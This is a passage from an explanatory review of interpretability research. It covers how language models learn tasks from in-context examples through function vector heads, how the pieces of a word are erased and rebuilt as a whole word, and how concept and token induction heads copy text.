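Removing the heads is a more direct test. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced a head's output with its average over many tasks, which erases whatever the head contributes to a specific task. They identified the function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured how much ablating them hurt performance on 19 others.

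Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many researchers had thought that these heads drive in-context learning. Some heads belong to both groups. In GPT-J, three of the ten function vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified also behave like induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the heads that ranked high on both measures, removing the other induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still cut accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

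Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

The ablation result is good evidence that models need these heads when they learn from examples, but weaker evidence about the function vector itself. The vector keeps only each head's average output for a task, whereas ablating a head also removes anything it contributes about the particular prompt.

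### Tasks that function vectors handle badly

In GPT-J, function vectors had little effect on finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of a review, naming an athlete's sport or making a first letter lowercase, though GPT-J can at least partly learn these tasks from examples.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy at forming past tenses was between 82% and 98% in all six models, while accuracy at reversing the letters of a word ranged from 3% to 39%. Accuracy at naming a thing's category was 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma, so the task alone does not determine accuracy. The vectors worked best where a model already did fairly well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, which suggests that they activate abilities the model already has.

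The paper's title refers to 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In these, the vector worked even though the logit lens could hardly find the answer at any layer when the model ran without the vector. In three other combinations, the logit lens could read the answer but the vector failed. These results fit the view that function vectors start a computation instead of strengthening an answer already present. However, in five of the ten cases, a small trained network could read the answer from the same hidden states, so the model held it there in some other form.

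Nadaf's vectors are differences between average hidden states with and without examples, whereas the original method sums head outputs. The test prompts also name the task ("The opposite of X is"), and each accuracy is the best over many layers and strengths. These choices limit how far the figures apply to the original method. Averages can also hide failures. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that a related kind of steering vector moved about a third of test cases in the wrong direction.

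Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for some failures. They propose that an injected task vector acts like a single example, blended from the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified one-layer transformer, a blended example with input $x_{tv}$ and output $y_{tv}$ gives this prediction for a new query x:

$$\hat{y} \propto y_{tv}\,(x_{tv} \cdot x)$$

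One blended example can represent only very simple rules, because the prediction is a multiple of the same output for every query. Dong and colleagues designed two-way mapping tasks that no such rule can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models too. Injecting several vectors into a prompt with examples improved results on a range of tasks. But the theory applies only loosely to real models. A large model has already learned antonyms in training, so one pair such as "hot" and "cold" may be enough to identify the task.

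### One task, several representations

If a function vector represented "antonym" in general, the format of the examples should hardly matter. Todd and colleagues had tried 20 other prompt layouts in GPT-J, and the vectors still reached 40% accuracy on bare prompts, but these layouts differed only in labels and separators. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made larger changes in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracting vectors for seven tasks from English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same task, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

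In their example with the word "salty", the prompt mixed antonym pairs with translations into French, and Llama 3.1 70B leaned toward translating. An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples instead raised the probability of the first pieces of French words for "sweet". One from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which starts an answer in that format.

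Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs are similar for the same task in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But the vectors had almost no effect on bare prompts, and almost none of the heads were function vector heads. So the models do represent the task in a general way, but that representation does not seem to drive their answers.

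In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted working function vectors from short written instructions. The attention heads involved only partly overlapped with those for examples, and using both kinds of vector together worked better than using either alone.

Todd and Bau later helped look for something that instruction prompts and example prompts do share. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they and their coauthors (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to individual heads and found some whose outputs decode to words describing the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. They call these lexical task heads and distinguish them from function vector heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt shared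 an average of 73% of these heads. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens is on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. Patching the heads' average outputs into bare prompts gives firmer evidence, but this recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

Yang and colleagues use these heads to explain why a model can do a task with one prompt and fail with another. The heads were less active on prompts where the model failed, and strengthening them fixed some of the failures. An ambiguous example can also cause a failure. One prompt pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6," a missile, with "North Korea," and then gives "Bluesmobile," the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer is the maker, Dodge, but the second pair also fits naming a product's country, and the model answers "America." On prompts with such a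 pair, the heads for naming the maker were less active and the heads for naming the country were more active.

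## Token erasure and concept induction: how word pieces become words and are copied

Llama 2 7B reads the word "northeastern" as four tokens: "n," "ort," "he" and "astern." None of them means "north" or "east," so the model cannot get the word's meaning by combining those of its tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) call such words "lexical items," along with names like "Neil Young" and phrases like "break a leg." They argue that a model needs an implicit vocabulary, some store that links these token sequences to meanings, and they looked for traces of it in the hidden states.

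They looked at the last token in particular because earlier studies, including one that Bau co-wrote, had found that a model gathers facts about a name at the name's last token. Models process text from left to right, so when a model reaches "Space", the token that distinguishes the Space Needle from *Space Jam* is still to come. The patches in the clinical study also worked best, on average, at the last token of the disease name.

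### Erasure at the last token

If the hidden state at "Wars" represents *Star Wars*, it might simply contain a record of the token "Star." To test this, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from a single hidden state in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each layer had its own probes, for positions from three tokens back to one token ahead. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

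On ordinary text, the probes gradually got worse at identifying the current and preceding tokens in higher layers. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, both for "Wars" and for "Star" before it. Feucht and colleagues found this drop, called token erasure, in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 completes correctly and at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. The drop was weak or absent at the first and middle tokens of a name. When a name was only one token long, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly every time. The effect therefore seems to come from assembling a word out of pieces.

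### Reading out the implicit vocabulary

If erasure marks the end of a lexical item, it should also help to find lexical items that nobody has listed in advance. Feucht and colleagues defined an erasure score for any sequence of n tokens. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{erasure score} = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

Each D is a drop, or a sum of drops, in the probability of the correct token from layer 1 to layer 9. Two probes measure each drop by reading the hidden state at the same position, one at each layer. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop when the probes at the last token predict that token itself. For the other drops, probes at every position in the sequence predict the tokens one and two places back. $D_{\text{inside}}$ is the sum of the drops for predicted tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ is the sum for those before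 it.

"Calgary" enters Llama 2 as "Cal," "g" and "ary." With n = 3 there are seven drops. The one for "ary" itself counts in the word's favor. The other six look back one or two tokens:

| Position | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| "Cal" | before the word: subtract | before the word: subtract |
| "g" | "Cal": add | before the word: subtract |
| "ary" | "g": add | "Cal": add |

Suppose each of the four drops that count in favor is 0.6 and each of the three that count against is 0.1. The score is then (2.4 − 0.3) / 7 = 0.3. With the same drops, the fragment "g, ary" scores only (1.2 − 1.3) / 5 = −0.02, because "Cal" now lies outside the sequence and its erasure counts against the fragment.

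The procedure divides up a document by scoring every possible sequence, keeping the highest-scoring one, and repeatedly adding the next highest that doesn't overlap those already kept, until they cover the whole text. Feucht and colleagues ran it on 500 Wikipedia articles and collected the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once. They got about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2, of which 44.9% were words or names, and about 900 from Llama 3, of which only 5% were. Recall was very low, at 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles for Llama 2 and about 0.1% for Llama 3. Llama 2's recall fell to 0.2% or 0.3% when the procedure stopped at layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9.

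Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions because its token vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's and already contains more whole words. "Gold medalists" and "by per capita income" fit this explanation. But the list also includes "its population was" and "order of the NK," and in an article about a swimmer, the top sequence ran from the end of one sentence into the next. These look like errors, but Feucht and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that there is no ground truth for which units the model uses, so nobody can be sure.

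The scores are also hard to interpret because they partly measure something other than erasure. In a two-token sequence, only two of the five drops count in its favor, so erasure alone can't raise the score above 0.4. Yet "storm," split into two tokens, scored 0.716 in Llama 2. By the published formula, this is possible only if the tokens before "storm" became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

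### Whether the pieces are gone

When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't read. There is even a proof that it never disappears completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider the distance between the final hidden states r that two different prompts s and s′ produce at their last tokens, as a function of the model's weights θ:

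$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The operations in a standard transformer are so smooth that h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. Some weights separate the two prompts, so h is not zero for all weights. Random starting weights almost surely miss the thin set, and gradient descent does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons across six trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

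In principle, then, a hidden state still identifies the entire text up to that point, including "n," "ort" and "he." But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the differences between hidden states are large enough for later layers to use, and it doesn't provide a practical way to read the text from one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly, but their algorithm needs the hidden state at every position. It tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the hidden states at all positions and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

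In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence about what the model itself can use. They took the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word and substituted it for the word in a prompt to repeat that word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the complete word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 77.4% of the words, a state from at least one layer worked.

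These results are compatible with token erasure if the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word and can spell the word from that. A linear probe could hardly do the same, because the split into tokens is arbitrary and the probe would have to learn word by word which pieces belong to which meaning. Feucht and colleagues report that the typical test sequence never occurred in the probes' training data. They checked this to make sure that names were not at a special disadvantage, but it also gave the probes little chance to learn how these words are spelled. In token erasure, the model probably changes how it represents the pieces rather than losing them.

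Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the whole-word representation forms. In the first two or three layers, the last token attends strongly to the earlier pieces, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. MLP layers then add a vector for the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, Kaplan and colleagues split ordinary words such as "eating" into two tokens and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

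Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the two steps of rebuilding a word from its pieces. They split "poor" into "po" and "or," which Llama 2 7B rebuilds well, and "error" into "err" and "or," which it rebuilds badly. For thousands of such pairs, they copied the second layer's attention output at the shared second piece from the good run into the bad one. This closed 53% of the gap between the bad run and a full reconstruction of the good run's word. When the words shared their first piece instead, as in "folder" and "food," patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one.

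Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labor in all twelve models they tested. This fits well with erasure in the early layers, but their measure compares a split word with its single-token form, so it doesn't work for words like "northeastern" that have no such form.

### Two routes for copying

If the last token of a word holds the meaning of the whole word, an attention head could copy the word from that token in one step. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do this. The induction heads known from earlier work, which they call token induction heads, copy one token at a time. This doesn't help translate "pommes de terre" as "potatoes," because the two languages split the same meaning into different numbers of tokens.

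The paper's title refers to research on human reading that describes one route from letters to sounds and another directly from a written word to its meaning. Some patients with damage to the first route read "canary" as "parrot."

To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with random tokens followed by a word or name, such as "waxwing" ("w," "ax," "wing"). The same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w," so that a model that copies should continue with "ax." In a corrupted version, other tokens replace the first half of the prompt and there is nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues saved a head's output from the intact run at the last random token before the second "w" and patched it into the corrupted run. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the second token, $c_2$, over a set C of 1,024 names:

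$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

At the patched position, a head that copies one token at a time would fetch only "w," which is already in the prompt. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably fetched "waxwing" as a whole. To find token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token. Few heads ranked high on both measures. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether some heads simply copy longer stretches of arbitrary tokens, but the strongest such effects were at most a third as large as those for names.

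All these effects are small. The top concept induction head in Llama 2 7B scored 0.0011, so it raised the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the runner-up scored about a tenth of that. The scores rank the heads, but the evidence for what the heads do comes mainly from where they attend and from experiments on many heads at once.

When the model is about to copy "windowpane" ("window," "p," "ane"), token induction heads attend to "window." Concept induction heads attend to the last token, "ane," as a head should if it copies the whole word. This pattern holds on average, but not for every head. In Llama 2 7B, the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to last tokens, and a few heads attended to both positions.

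### Removing one route

To test the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the same list in translation with the last entry missing. In other tests, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies, and the copying tests used either English words or random tokens. In Llama 2 7B, ablating token induction heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating concept induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, as expected if either type of head is enough for that task.

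Without its top 32 token induction heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines," and the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines." Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Other examples went less well. In OLMo 2 7B's version, the narrator reread the lines instead of the comments, and of the four models, only Llama 3 rewrote the code without changing what it did. When Llama 2 had to repeat an entire word list, it wrote sentences containing the words. The list tests are easier because the prompt already contains nine of the ten answers. The concept route evidently preserves much of the meaning but is not a reliable substitute for exact copying.

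The separation was also less clear in some models. In OLMo, ablating concept induction heads damaged the copying of random tokens as well. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two mechanisms may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Nobody has tested this idea by training Pythia for longer, so having two separate mechanisms may not be a general property of language models.

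### Which word, and in which language

To translate a word, a model must keep track of both the word and the target language. Feucht and colleagues tested whether different heads carry these two pieces of information. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 7B then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the word but not the target language.

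Patching function vector heads had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. This is consistent with the idea that function vector heads carry the task, and it explains why ablating either group of heads damages translation.

The contrast depends on the languages, though. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Patching concept induction heads worked least well from French–English to German–Russian, where patching function vector heads worked best. The two groups of heads also overlap, since in both Llama models the top concept induction head is the top function vector head.

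### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used the weights of these heads to separate a word's meaning from its spelling. What a head copies from a position depends on two matrices: V picks out part of the hidden state there, and O turns it into the vector that the head adds elsewhere. Feucht, Wallace and Bau multiplied the two matrices for each of the top 80 concept induction heads and added up the products:

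$$L = \sum_{(l,h)} O_{l,h}\,V_{l,h}$$

Multiplying a hidden state by L should keep what these heads would copy, which is mostly meaning. An old test from research on word vectors checks whether Athens − Greece + China lands closest to Beijing. On this test, Llama 2 7B's hidden states gave 80% accuracy when multiplied by L and 47% without it. The corresponding matrix for token induction heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices could be reduced to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions with no loss of accuracy, so the relevant information takes up only a small part of the hidden state.

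The test is fairly lenient, because the answer only has to be the closest to the sum among the words in the same task, not among all words. Results also varied for no obvious reason. They were less accurate for forms like "dancing" than for capital cities, even though the forms seem simpler. When the answer was wrong, it was often one of the words in the sum. Antonyms cannot work this way, for the same reason that a function vector for antonyms can't be a fixed step from one word to another.

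### Learning tasks without learning to copy

Some of OLMo's concept induction heads worked as token induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt had seen a similar development in function vector heads. Models might therefore need to learn to copy tokens before they can learn tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a paper for the EMNLP 2026 conference from Bau's group, without Wallace.

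They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, they ignored prediction errors on any token that the model could have predicted by finding the preceding token earlier in the text and copying what came next. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the other model 13.3%. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect (93.5%), so the drop was due to which tokens were left out.

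Şahin and colleagues then compared the fully trained models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the model with little training in copying averaged 19.5%. The second model also developed function vector heads and concept induction heads, so neither kind requires strong token copying, at least in models of this size. However, the second model still had some weak induction heads.

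In a further test, the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer. The ordinary model's average accuracy fell to 15.1%, while the other model's reached 22.1%. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. When the task is to judge a review's sentiment, for instance, removing the right answer leaves only examples with the wrong one, which misleads a model that tends to copy. The ordinary model's accuracy on that task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The averages also include tasks that neither model had learned, including antonyms, where both stayed below 3%.
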